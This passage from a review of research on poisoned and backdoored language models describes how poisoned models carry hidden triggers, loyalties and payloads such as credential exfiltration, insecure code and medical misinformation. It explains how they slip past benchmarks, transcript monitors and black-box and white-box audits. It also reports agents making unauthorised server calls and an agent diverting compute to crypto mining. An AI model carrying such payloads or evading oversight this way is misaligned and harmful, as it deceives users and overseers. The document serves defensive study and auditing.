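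In another run, the change was sudden. Qwen3-8B made no calls to the server during the first 144 training steps, so an audit in that period would have found nothing, but by step 300 it made them in nearly every answer. In a version with a trigger, Qwen3-8B's call rate rose from about 1% to 30% on held-out questions containing the trigger and stayed at zero on questions without it.

#### Where amplification failed

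Lai and colleagues repeated the procedure on a second model that they had fine-tuned with a smaller share of poisoned data. After the same 600 steps, reinforcement learning had not amplified the behaviour. This is plausibly because training can only reinforce answers that the model samples, so it cannot amplify a behaviour too rare to appear among them.

Lai and colleagues then had the server add a product recommendation to its correct answers, with an instruction to copy it. The recommendation earned no reward, but the model copied it along with the correct answers, which did. On 103 held-out questions about 3D printers, the share of Qwen3-8B's answers that mentioned the promoted brand rose from 7% to 68%. When the server supplied insecure code instead, the share of insecure answers to held-out coding questions rose from 6% to 72%, counting only answers written without the server's help.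 The share for an unpoisoned model stayed at 2%.

Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to copy the advertisement, replying, "That appears to be an attempt to get me to advertise a product." But it still sent users' questions to the server. Its safety training had taught it to reject the advertising, but the request for information looked ordinary and gave it no obvious reason to refuse. Lai and colleagues did not test whether it would also reject a subtler bias.

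The experimental conditions favoured the attacker. The server had to be reachable throughout training, and it held the correct answer to every training and test question because they all came from public datasets. Private questions would reduce this advantage, though the attacker could still answer them with a stronger model. Blocking outbound connections during training would remove it.

#### Auditing the transcripts

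A developer who read the training transcripts could in principle have seen the calls. Lai and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3, a classifier for harmful content, on 409 transcripts sampled from Claude Haiku 4.5's training. It flagged 13, none of which involved a call to the server. The classifier looks for toxic text, and the calls contained none.

They also used Claude Haiku as an auditor and revised its instructions several times to reduce false alarms. With the best instructions, it flagged 22 transcripts, only one of which was a real case (4.5% precision). They don't say how many unauthorised calls the sample contained, so the share that the auditor missed is unknown. False alarms also waste reviewers' time, but the bigger problem is that the auditor didn't reliably recognise the calls as unauthorised.

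Lai and colleagues think that a reviewer looking specifically for unusual tool calls would probably have caught them. Network logs should make this easier, because they record every connection to an unfamiliar server, however innocent the text looks. Lai and colleagues cite an incident, which involved no poisoning, in which an Alibaba agent opened a hidden connection during reinforcement learning and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency. Firewall alerts revealed this after the training run's own monitoring missed it.

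### When further training does weaken a backdoor

Even training that never includes the trigger can damage a backdoor, because the backdoor and the model's ordinary abilities share the same weights. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, describe this with a standard approximation. Let L be the backdoor loss, which is low when the model is very likely to carry out the payload after the trigger. A step of clean training subtracts η · g_clean from the weights, where η is a small number and g_clean is the gradient of the clean loss, the direction in which errors on the clean data increase fastest. The backdoor loss then becomes approximately

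L_after ≈ L_before − η · (g_backdoor · g_clean),

where g_backdoor is the gradient of the backdoor loss. If the two gradients are at right angles, their product is zero and the step leaves the backdoor alone. If the product is negative, the step raises the backdoor loss and so weakens the backdoor. If it is positive, clean training strengthens the backdoor. The formula describes one small step, and the gradients change as training proceeds, so it cannot predict the outcome of a whole training run.

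Zhan and colleagues tested software agents with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. The backdoor made them send a file of credentials to an attacker when a certain comment appeared in the code they were working on. In all three models, the product was negative at the start and clean fine-tuning weakened the backdoor.

| Parameters | Before clean training | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
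|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

These single-attempt rates are each based on 100 triggered prompts, so a change of one percentage point is not meaningful. In a second test, which placed the trigger as early as possible in the task, the 30-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 6% to 12% after reinforcement learning, which could also be chance. Unlike the payload in Lai and colleagues' experiment, this one did not help the agent earn its reward, which may be why reinforcement learning mostly left it in place.

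Backdoors that are stronger initially survive better. Among variants that differed mainly in the initial backdoor loss, the weakest still worked on 23% of triggered prompts after clean fine-tuning, and the strongest on up to 95%. Zhan and colleagues also showed that a supplier can deliberately prepare a model so more of the backdoor survives, so the figures in the table are not an upper limit. But planting the backdoor cut the largest model's success on ordinary software tasks from 33.7% to 6.7%, which a customer would probably notice.

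#### Training against the payload

Clean training works best when it contradicts the payload, even if it never includes the trigger. Souly and colleagues countered their German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo with German questions answered in English. None of these examples contained the trigger, but 100 of them brought the backdoor's success rate below 30%. This method requires the developer to know what the backdoor does, but not what triggers it. Less targeted training can also work if there is enough of it. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning and followed it with about 100,000 harmless examples, the attack success rate fell almost to zero.

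The same reasoning probably explains why preference training worked so well in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers planted a backdoor that unlocked harmful answers in four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples in the fine-tuning data gave an attack success rate above 90%. They then applied clean preference training, which taught the models to prefer harmless answers when given harmful requests. Two different methods of preference training each reduced the success rate to nearly zero.

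Sanderson and colleagues nevertheless conclude that preference training had deactivated the backdoor without eliminating it. In one test, they reversed 5% of the comparisons used to train the reward model, so that it favoured harmful answers when the trigger was present. This brought the backdoor back in a model fine-tuned on poisoned data, but had no meaningful effect on one fine-tuned on clean data. An attacker who wants to reactivate the backdoor this way must be able to poison both training stages, or have an accomplice who can poison the second.

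Training that contradicts the payload doesn't always remove it. The adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* contradicted the payload, but the model learned to produce it only in response to the real trigger. The paper's larger models and more extensive poisoning may explain why the payload survived, but no experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

#### The cost of forceful retraining

A developer can retrain harder, but the model loses some of its abilities. *When the World Lies* (2026) reports an experiment on a world model, a network that predicts the results of actions and can be used to train a controller. After gentle fine-tuning of a poisoned world model on clean data, the controller scored 952 normally and 17 with the trigger. After more forceful fine-tuning, it scored 648 normally and 670 with the trigger. An unpoisoned world model scored 957 after gentle fine-tuning but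 only 156 after forceful fine-tuning. With less clean data, forceful fine-tuning ruined both models. These numbers don't apply to language models, but a developer who doesn't know whether a language model is poisoned faces the same choice between gentle fine-tuning, which may leave the poison in place, and forceful fine-tuning, which may damage a clean model.

Defenders also struggle to know when to stop training, because measuring the attack success rate requires the trigger. Without it, a backdoor that works 20% of the time looks much like one that is gone. A defender who has the trigger can use more precise methods. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) edits the weights so that the model answers triggered prompts as though the trigger were absent, and assumes the defender can already produce such prompts. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) explores a way around that requirement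 by planting eight backdoors in a model, removing one at a time and measuring how the others change. If removing a known backdoor also weakened unknown ones, a defender could clean a model without first finding its trigger.

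## Why a poisoned model passes its tests

Developers test a model before they release it, and customers often test it again before they adopt it. They run it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and sometimes audit it by having people or other models question it for signs of hidden behaviour. A poisoned model can pass all these tests because each test measures the model's behaviour only on the inputs it contains.

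### What a clean record proves

Random tests can miss a poisoned model's failures if they are rare. If a model misbehaves on a share p of all inputs, it passes N randomly chosen tests with probability (1 − p)^N. Testers who see no failures can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that makes this probability less than 0.05. Setting the probability equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/N, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as one in 3,333. At that rate, an assistant that handles a million requests a day would fail about 300 times a day.

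For a backdoor, p is the share of inputs that contain the trigger multiplied by the attack success rate. If one ordinary message in ten million contains the trigger and the payload always follows, 10,000 random tests have a 0.1% chance of finding it. The testers' bound is still correct, since the model fails on fewer than one ordinary message in 3,333. But the 3/N rule covers only inputs drawn from the same population as the tests, so it gives no protection against an attacker who knows the trigger and uses it deliberately.

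An attacker can widen this gap. Banerjee and Aarne describe a backdoor that requires two conditions at once, one of which doesn't occur in the developer's test environment. Even if each condition occurred there independently in one input out of 10,000, both would occur together in only one out of 100 million.

### How many triggers there are

Testers could instead try the possible triggers systematically. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a typical size, allows 100,000^k phrases of k tokens.

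| Length of phrase | Possible phrases | Time to try each once, at 1,000 per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 100,000 | 100 seconds |
| 2 tokens | 10 billion | 116 days |
| 3 tokens | 10^15 | about 32,000 years |
| 4 tokens | 10^20 | about 3 billion years |

Most of these phrases are nonsense, and an attacker who wants victims to type the trigger unprompted needs a natural phrase. But even 10,000 common words make a trillion three-word phrases, which would take 32 years to test. One attempt per phrase is also too few if the payload appears only some of the time or only in certain tasks.

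Testers can find a trigger more easily when it is a topic or a situation, because many wordings activate it and they need only one. The search is also easier when the application limits what the trigger could plausibly be, for example to the names of a company's customers.

### Damage that benchmarks miss

A poisoned model can pass a benchmark even if the poison has no trigger. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber and colleagues added false medical claims to The Pile, a widely used training dataset. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8% after they used 2,000 articles to replace one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of the field, reports that the model's scores did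 not change on standard language benchmarks, which were not designed to detect vaccine misinformation.

Alber and colleagues had more success checking the model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between medical concepts. This method caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were in fact harmful. Testers don't need to know what the poison was, but they do need a trusted reference, and many of the subjects people ask models about don't have one.

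Weight tampering can be just as hard to detect. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues inserted false biomedical facts into a model by changing 1.1% of its weights, and the model maintained its performance on other biomedical tasks.

#### Comparing a poisoned model with its clean twin

In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on clean and poisoned answers to the same medical tasks. The poisoned answers discouraged vaccination, recommended dangerous drug combinations or ordered unnecessary diagnostic tests. They then compared each poisoned model with its clean counterpart on three public sets of medical questions.

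| What the poison targeted | MedQA, clean → poisoned | MedMCQA, clean → poisoned | PubMedQA, clean → poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine advice | 81.9% → 78.9% | 73.6% → 69.9% | 64.3% → 62.3% |
| Drug combinations | 80.8% → 80.2% | 73.1% → 71.7% | 67.7% → 61.2% |
| Diagnostic tests | 80.2% → 81.5% | 72.4% → 72.7% | 61.6% → 64.3% |

The poisoned vaccine model lost 3.7 points on MedMCQA, and the poisoned drug model lost 6.5 points on PubMedQA. Both losses are more than three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Yang and colleagues therefore slightly understate the damage when they conclude that the poison had little or no effect on general performance. But a customer who receives only the poisoned drug model has no clean version to compare it with. Its 61.2% on PubMedQA would look normal, since one of the clean models scored 61.6%.

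Tests on the right subject exposed the same models immediately. Given real patients' notes, the clean model recommended vaccination in 99.5% of cases and the poisoned one in 20.4%. The rate of dangerous drug combinations rose from 0.5% to 60.2%. The poisoned model behaved this way without a trigger, so a tester who asked about vaccines for a handful of patients would have noticed. A hospital can't anticipate every false claim, but it can list the decisions most likely to hurt patients and test each one.

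#### A security tool with a blind spot

*On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (Karlsen and Eilertsen, 2025) describes a hypothetical security team that adopts a fine-tuned model because it scores better than the original. The model sorts security alerts into benign and malicious. An attacker has added malicious alerts from one user, labelled as benign, to the training data.

| Version | Llama-3.1-8B: accuracy | Qwen3-4B: accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B: targeted user's malicious alerts dismissed | Qwen3-4B: targeted user's malicious alerts dismissed |
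|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18.0% | 17.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned on clean data | 96% | 86% | 20% | 71% |
| Fine-tuned on poisoned data | 82.7% | 82.7% | 100% | 100% |

A team that compared the poisoned model with the original would see a large improvement in accuracy. Both the poison and the choice of accuracy as the measure would mislead the team. In the clean dataset, 85% of the alerts were benign, so a program that labelled every alert benign would have scored about 85%, higher than either poisoned model. The share of malicious alerts that the model caught would have been a more informative measure.

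The experiment is better evidence for Llama than for Qwen. The poisoned Llama was 13 points less accurate than the clean version, but the imagined team has no clean version to compare it with. The poisoned Qwen was only about three points less accurate, which could be chance in a test set of roughly 100 alerts, and even the clean Qwen dismissed 71% of the targeted user's malicious alerts. The alerts were also synthetic and all had the same simple structure, so the rates may not apply to real security logs.

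A team could probably find this kind of backdoor by taking one malicious alert that the model classifies correctly and substituting each employee's name in turn. A company with 5,000 employees would need 5,000 tests per alert, which would take little compute. This works only because the trigger is on a short list the company already has.

### When benchmark scores do fall

Some poisoned models perform as well as clean ones on standard tests, but others do measurably worse. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review of risks in health systems, overstates this by describing compromised models as indistinguishable from benign ones under standard testing. The agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned during pretraining did match the abilities of clean agents at every later stage. But Zhan and colleagues' backdoor made their largest agent much worse at ordinary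 software tasks, and the poisoned versions of Llama and GPT-4o were also measurably less accurate. One likely reason for the difference is that poison made up only 0.1% of the pretraining data in Hu and colleagues' experiment, but a much larger share of the fine-tuning data in the medical and security studies.

Benchmarks therefore have a fair chance of catching heavy or clumsy poisoning if the tester has baseline scores for comparison. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers run automated tests on every checkpoint saved during training. A sudden drop in scores between two checkpoints would show roughly when something went wrong. Comparing checkpoints would not help if the poison was present from the start of pretraining, because every checkpoint would be affected.

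### Auditing for a secret loyalty

A black-box audit uses only a model's inputs and outputs, as a benchmark does, but the auditor suspects hidden behaviour and can adapt the questions. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested how much an auditor has to know beforehand to detect such behaviour. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-Instruct models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to be secretly loyal to one politician. If a user with extreme views wanted to take drastic action that would help this politician, the models encouraged it, even when the action was violent. Otherwise they were supposed to behave like ordinary assistants.

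At all three model sizes, the loyalty appeared in about 70% of 200 test conversations that met the condition. But it appeared in at most 5 of 200 conversations about the target politician that did not meet the condition, and in at most 1 of 100 that met it but were about someone else. On ordinary conversations, the models' next-token predictions were almost the same as before the fine-tuning.

This precision came from training examples in which the model refused to help. A 7-billion-parameter version trained without those examples also showed the behaviour in 19 of 100 conversations about other politicians, and in 39 of 100 in which the user held extreme views against the chosen politician.

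#### Five levels of knowledge

Lamerton and Roger audited the models with five techniques:

- asking directly about the loyalty
- writing the first words of the model's answer and letting it continue
- doing the same with what looked like its private reasoning
- dropping the chat format and having it continue plain text
- letting it write the user's side of the conversation as well as its own

The researchers wrote ten prompts for each technique and sampled three answers to each, which gave 150 answers per model at each level of knowledge. A judging model flagged possible detections, and the researchers checked every one by hand.

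| What the auditor knew | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2. Models can also have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3. Level 2, plus the condition that activates this loyalty | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4. Level 2, plus the politician's name | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| 5. Both the condition and the name | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

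Even the less selective version trained without refusals went undetected at the first three levels. Knowing the condition alone did not help, perhaps because the user in the conversation has to want to help a particular politician, and an auditor cannot act that out without the name. At level 4, direct questioning worked best on the 7-billion-parameter model, with 5 detections in 30 answers. The unmodified models produced no detections at any level.

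Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model, and ran 20 audits per model at each level. At the first three levels the behaviour never appeared, and Petri's scores for the loyal models stayed close to those for the unmodified ones. With full knowledge, the behaviour appeared in 40%, 50% and 40% of audits, from the smallest model to the largest. But the unmodified 1.5-billion-parameter model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of audits, so seeing the behaviour didn't prove that anyone had planted it.

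A better test is to change the name and keep everything else the same. When Lamerton and Roger did this with the 7-billion-parameter model and their original five techniques, they detected the loyalty in 18% of answers for the right politician and in 4–8% for four others. An auditor could in principle search for an unknown loyalty by testing every plausible combination of beneficiary and condition. With 1,000 beneficiaries, 100 conditions and 20 conversations for each combination, that would take two million conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider an exhaustive search prohibitive. A large developer could perhaps afford one of this size, but testing 100,000 combinations with 20 conversations each would produce many false leads, and the list might not include the right condition.

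#### How much the zeros prove

The 3/N rule applies to auditors' failures too. Zero detections in 150 answers is compatible with a true detection rate of up to 2% per answer, and zero in the 30 answers for a single technique is compatible with a rate of up to about 10%. If the true rate were 1%, an auditor who collected 300 independent answers would have a 95% chance of at least one detection. The experiment therefore shows that a brief audit is likely to fail, but it is weaker evidence about a persistent one. Pooling the three models and the first three levels gives 1,350 answers without a detection, which would lower the upper bound to about 0.2% if the answers were independent, but they were not, because the researchers reused a small set of prompts.

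The scoring was also strict, because the judging model was told to accept an admission only if it included the politician, the condition and the behaviour. A real auditor would follow up a partial answer, such as the right name with the wrong condition.

Lamerton and Roger used only fine-tuning to plant the loyalty, and they didn't test whether it would survive further training. It also appeared less reliably in Petri's conversations than in their own test set. Some of the audits may therefore have failed because the behaviour was fragile, and a fragile loyalty is less useful to an attacker. An attacker with more resources might produce a loyalty that works in more situations, but that would also give auditors more chances to see it.

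#### What the training data revealed

Reviewing the data worked better than questioning the models. Lamerton and Roger trained three more 7-billion-parameter models on data in which 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the examples were poisoned. They lowered the share by adding clean conversations, while keeping the models' exposure to poisoned examples roughly constant. The loyalty still appeared in 61.5%, 64.5% and 55.5%, respectively, of the conversations that met the condition.

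They then drew 100 conversations at random from each dataset and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning each one was, from 1 to 5, without describing the attack to it.

| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of those, poisoned | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 33% |

One correct alarm is enough to start an investigation, so even the result in the last row is a success for the defender. But these rates are based on only 15 flagged conversations, and the poison was easy to recognise because it openly encouraged political violence. Draganov and colleagues' harmless-looking data would probably have received low ratings.

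The loyalty also needed far more poisoned data than a simple backdoor. With the same fine-tuning method, the model learned to respond to a fixed phrase with a fixed sentence every time after fewer than 900 training examples. The loyalty took the full dataset of about 60,000 conversations, roughly 65% of them poisoned. An attacker who wants such flexible behaviour may therefore have to leave much more evidence in the training data.

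### What black-box audits do find

An audit that finds nothing is more informative if the auditors know how often their method finds behaviour that is there. They can measure this by planting something and then looking for it. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) uses planted secrets to measure what audits with a limited number of queries miss. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues similarly planted 14 hidden behaviours in 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B and trained the models not to admit to them. The behaviours included flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests.

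An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, 35.5% of runs succeeded. The agent did best on behaviours that appear in everyday answers. It succeeded in 60 of 64 runs on models that withheld information from users who might harm animals, but in only 17 of 64 on models that deferred to users even when the users were wrong.

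The most effective tool used a second model to write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue as plain text. This raised the success rate to 58.0%. The gain depended heavily on how the researchers had planted and hidden the behaviour. The average success rate across all tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

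One of the behaviours resembled a backdoor. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely revealed this. But when the agent had the model write the user's side of the conversation, it produced messages from invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, apparently because it was reproducing its training data. The agent followed this clue and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. A black-box audit can therefore recover a trigger without any hint from the attacker.

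Lamerton and Roger tried the same technique and found nothing until they supplied the politician's name. They used ten handwritten prompts, while Sheshadri and colleagues' tool could generate 100 at a time, so more effort might have produced a different result. Sheshadri and colleagues also acknowledge that the AuditBench models may be unusually easy to audit, because narrow fine-tuning tends to leave clear traces.

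Planted behaviour seems much easier to detect when the model readily talks about it. In an experiment reported in *How to train your model organism* (2026), an auditing agent tried to identify clinical biases planted in models. Black-box audits succeeded more often on models that put their bias into words, with a correlation of 0.79. An auditor who relies on conversation is therefore less likely to catch a model that acts on a trigger but never mentions it.

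## Whether inspecting the weights can find a backdoor

A white-box audit examines a model's weights and internal activity as well as its answers. This should help, because a backdoor must exist somewhere in the weights even when no test question activates it. Success can mean detecting a backdoor (correctly judging that the model has one), recovering its trigger (finding what activates it) or removing it (making it stop working). An auditor who recovers a trigger has also detected the backdoor, since typing in the trigger confirms it. But detecting a backdoor does not reveal its trigger, and neither detection nor trigger recovery guarantees removal.

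Recent detectors do well on simple backdoors. A Microsoft scanner, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), needs only the model's files. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) recovered triggers without running the suspect model. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built *ToxScreen*, a collection of about 800 poisoned models for testing detectors. They found that a simple look-up often worked if the trigger was on the auditor's list of candidates.

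| Method | What the auditor needs | Result on poisoned models | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner | The model's files | Detected 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed output and 5 of 6 that produce insecure code | None among 13 clean models |
| Khilar's weight statistic | The suspect's weights, its base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions of that base | Named part of the trigger in 14 of 14 models | 2 of 6 clean models, or none of 6 after a correction |
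| Hughes and colleagues' look-up | The weights, the behaviour to look for and a list that includes the trigger | Ranked the trigger first in 14 of 28 tests | No overall rate |

These false-alarm figures are imprecise. If a detector flags none of 13 clean models, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%, at 95% confidence. If it flags none of 6, the limit is 39%. Even a low rate matters to a site that hosts many models. If 10 out of 10,000 models are poisoned, a scanner that detects 88% of backdoors and flags 1% of clean models would raise about 9 correct alarms and 100 false ones, so only about 8% of its alarms would be correct. False alarms are easier to identify if the scanner also returns a suspected trigger, because staff can try the trigger and see what the model does.

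### Searching for the trigger

The most direct method is to search for an input that makes the model misbehave. Trying every phrase would take too long, so researchers usually use gradients to guide the search. For each position in a short string of tokens, a program estimates which replacements would most raise the probability of the unwanted output, tries the most promising ones and repeats. Such searches have a poor record on language models. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition, their recall on Pythia models was about 0.16, which Khilar described as comparable to sampling sentences at random.

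Hughes and colleagues tested the approach on backdoors in six models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The backdoors made the models comply with harmful requests, label harmful messages as safe, answer in a very negative tone, or disparage one particular person. The auditor could inspect the weights and knew which behaviour to look for, but had no training data or clean copy of the model and could not be certain that it was poisoned. Three gradient-based methods never recovered a planted trigger. They instead found ordinary jailbreaks, which are strings that produce the unwanted behaviour although nobody planted them. A model can have many such strings, and the search does not favour the planted one.

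For the much cruder look-up, Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary and added the planted trigger to the list. They inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the attack succeeded. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

The true trigger was on the list because the researchers put it there. A real auditor who drew 24,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 would have a 24% chance of including a given one-token trigger. Testing the whole vocabulary on 150 prompts would take 15 million answers, which a large developer could generate, but testing every two-token phrase would take 1.5 trillion. The experiment is therefore good evidence that auditors can recognise a trigger among many candidates, but weak evidence that they could find one if they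 had to compile the list themselves.

Hughes and colleagues conclude that the look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective. This holds only if "effective" means clearly more effective than random tokens. In one poisoned version of Qwen3-4B, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of the random candidates also made the model label harmful messages as safe, so the ranking was meaningless. In other models the trigger ranked 23rd and 345th. The researchers point out that a model so easily jailbroken is itself suspicious, although careless fine-tuning without poisoning could have the same effect.

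#### Separating triggers from jailbreaks

Hughes and colleagues also looked for a difference inside the model between planted triggers and ordinary jailbreaks. Let B measure the strength of the model's internal refusal signal on an input x, and let θ stand for the weights. The matrix

M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x

describes how a small change to the input alters the influence of the weights on the refusal signal. Its largest singular value, σ₁, measures how strong this coupling is at its strongest. For a candidate trigger c, the ratio

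ρ(c) = σ₁(with c) / σ₁(without c)

is low if adding c weakens the coupling. Planted triggers tended to have low ratios, which the researchers attribute to the backdoor bypassing the part of the model that produces refusals. Most ordinary jailbreaks had higher ones. Among candidates that worked on at least 30% of prompts, keeping only those with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. Hughes and colleagues give no exact rates for this filter, and their description of the method sets the cut-off at 0.70, so someone should test it with a fixed cut-off on new models.

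A backdoor with a broader trigger, trained on several ways of referring to Joe Biden, also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, with attack success rates of up to 97%. An auditor who tried any prominent American politician would have found it. But in the attack on one particular person, that person was the trigger, so a search through random tokens can't find the trigger unless the auditor already suspects who the target is.

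### Using what the model has memorised

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner draws its list of candidates from the model's output. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the researchers found that backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more often and more exactly than clean ones. The scanner prompts the model with only the marker that opens a user's turn, generates continuations under 510 different sampling settings, and collects the strings that recur. Searching these strings is far quicker than searching the whole vocabulary.

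The scanner then puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary questions and measures three effects that triggers had in the backdoored models:

- Little attention flows from the question to the candidate. Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens as it processes later ones, so a low value suggests that the model handles the candidate separately from the question.
- The output becomes more predictable, which appears as a fall in entropy.
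- The answer that the model would normally give becomes much less likely.

The score of a candidate x is a weighted average over the questions:

L(x) = average of [γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · log-probability of the normal answer].

All three terms should be low for a trigger. The ten lowest-scoring candidates go on to a final test of whether any of them changes the model's answers enough to count as a backdoor.

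The test models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner missed five fixed-output backdoors because it either failed to isolate the trigger in the leaked text or ranked it too low. Two earlier detection methods did worse on the same models. On 12 versions of Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the scanner detected 83% of the backdoors, while the earlier methods detected 77% and 42%.

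The scanner can expose a backdoor without recovering the exact trigger. In a 270-million-parameter Gemma model, single tokens from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, though Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to fragments. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly reports that words other than the planted trigger could elicit harmful answers. A company therefore can't make a model safe just by blocking the one phrase that an audit found.

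#### Where the scanner is likely to fail

Bullwinkel and colleagues assume no knowledge of the trigger or the payload, but their final test depends on the kind of payload. For fixed outputs, it measures whether a candidate trigger makes the model answer different questions alike. For insecure code, it uses a program that looks for security flaws and raises an alarm if the rate of flaws more than doubles. A user who didn't suspect insecure code would have no reason to run that version. For a payload such as a slight bias in hiring advice, someone would first have to devise a way to measure it.

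Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when a trigger leads to a fixed response, and that it can't examine a proprietary model available only through an online interface. All the backdoors used to test it came from fine-tuning on data with many poisoned examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't test whether a model memorises 250 poisoned documents from pretraining well enough to leak them after several more stages of training.

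Triggers that are topics seem to leak less readily than fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a model with a backdoor that responds to obsessive messages about Harry Potter. Of 512 short texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. This tested the scanner's premise with simpler sampling than the full scanner uses, so the full scanner might have done better.

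### Interpreting internal activity

Other researchers try to work out what a model's internal activity represents. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. If one of those features corresponded to a trigger, an auditor might be able to identify it.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Disabling certain other features suppressed it. An auditor can therefore find a reliable sign of a backdoor without finding the part of the model that needs to change. The researchers also knew the trigger in advance, which made the features much easier to find.

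Qin, Hua and colleagues tried the harder task of recovering a trigger when the auditor knows only the payload. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as a statement that it is a certain year. They searched for a change in the model's internal activity that produces the payload, then interpreted that change by comparing it with the features of a sparse autoencoder. Their methods recovered triggers from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

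A monitor can also use a model's internal activity to detect when a backdoor is firing. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats this as a separate problem from finding the trigger, because the monitor only has to recognise the trigger's effects after someone has used it.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar's method doesn't run the suspect model, so the audit can't set off a payload. It assumes that the suspect is a fine-tuned version of a known base model. If fine-tuning taught the model to respond to a particular token, the changes to the matrices that process that token should affect it unusually strongly.

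Let ΔW be the difference between a matrix in the suspect and the same matrix in a trusted reference model. Let x_k be the signal that reaches this matrix when the input ends in token k, measured in the base model. The effect of fine-tuning on the token is

σ(k) = ‖ΔW · x_k‖,

averaged over similar matrices in the same layer. A large σ(k) isn't suspicious by itself, because fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens whatever it teaches. The values of σ for two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore calculates the same quantity for pairs of clean fine-tuned models and converts each token's value into a standard score:

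z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k),

where μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation for that token among the clean pairs. The method reports the token with the highest score, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments. In a comparison on three backdoors, it recovered all three triggers with this conversion and none without it.

Khilar fixed the procedure before testing it on new triggers. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. SmolLM2 has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, and this result narrows the search to phrases that contain one known token.

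The two false alarms came from clean models that Khilar trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, so their weights had changed less than those of the clean models used for comparison. Rescaling the changes to a common size removed both false alarms, and the method still detected every backdoored model in that test.

All of this evidence comes from small models, with at most about half a billion parameters, that learned the same artificial question-answering task. When Khilar simulated an attacker who knew the statistic and trained the model to evade it, the number of triggers recovered fell from 2 of 2 to none, and the backdoor still worked every time.

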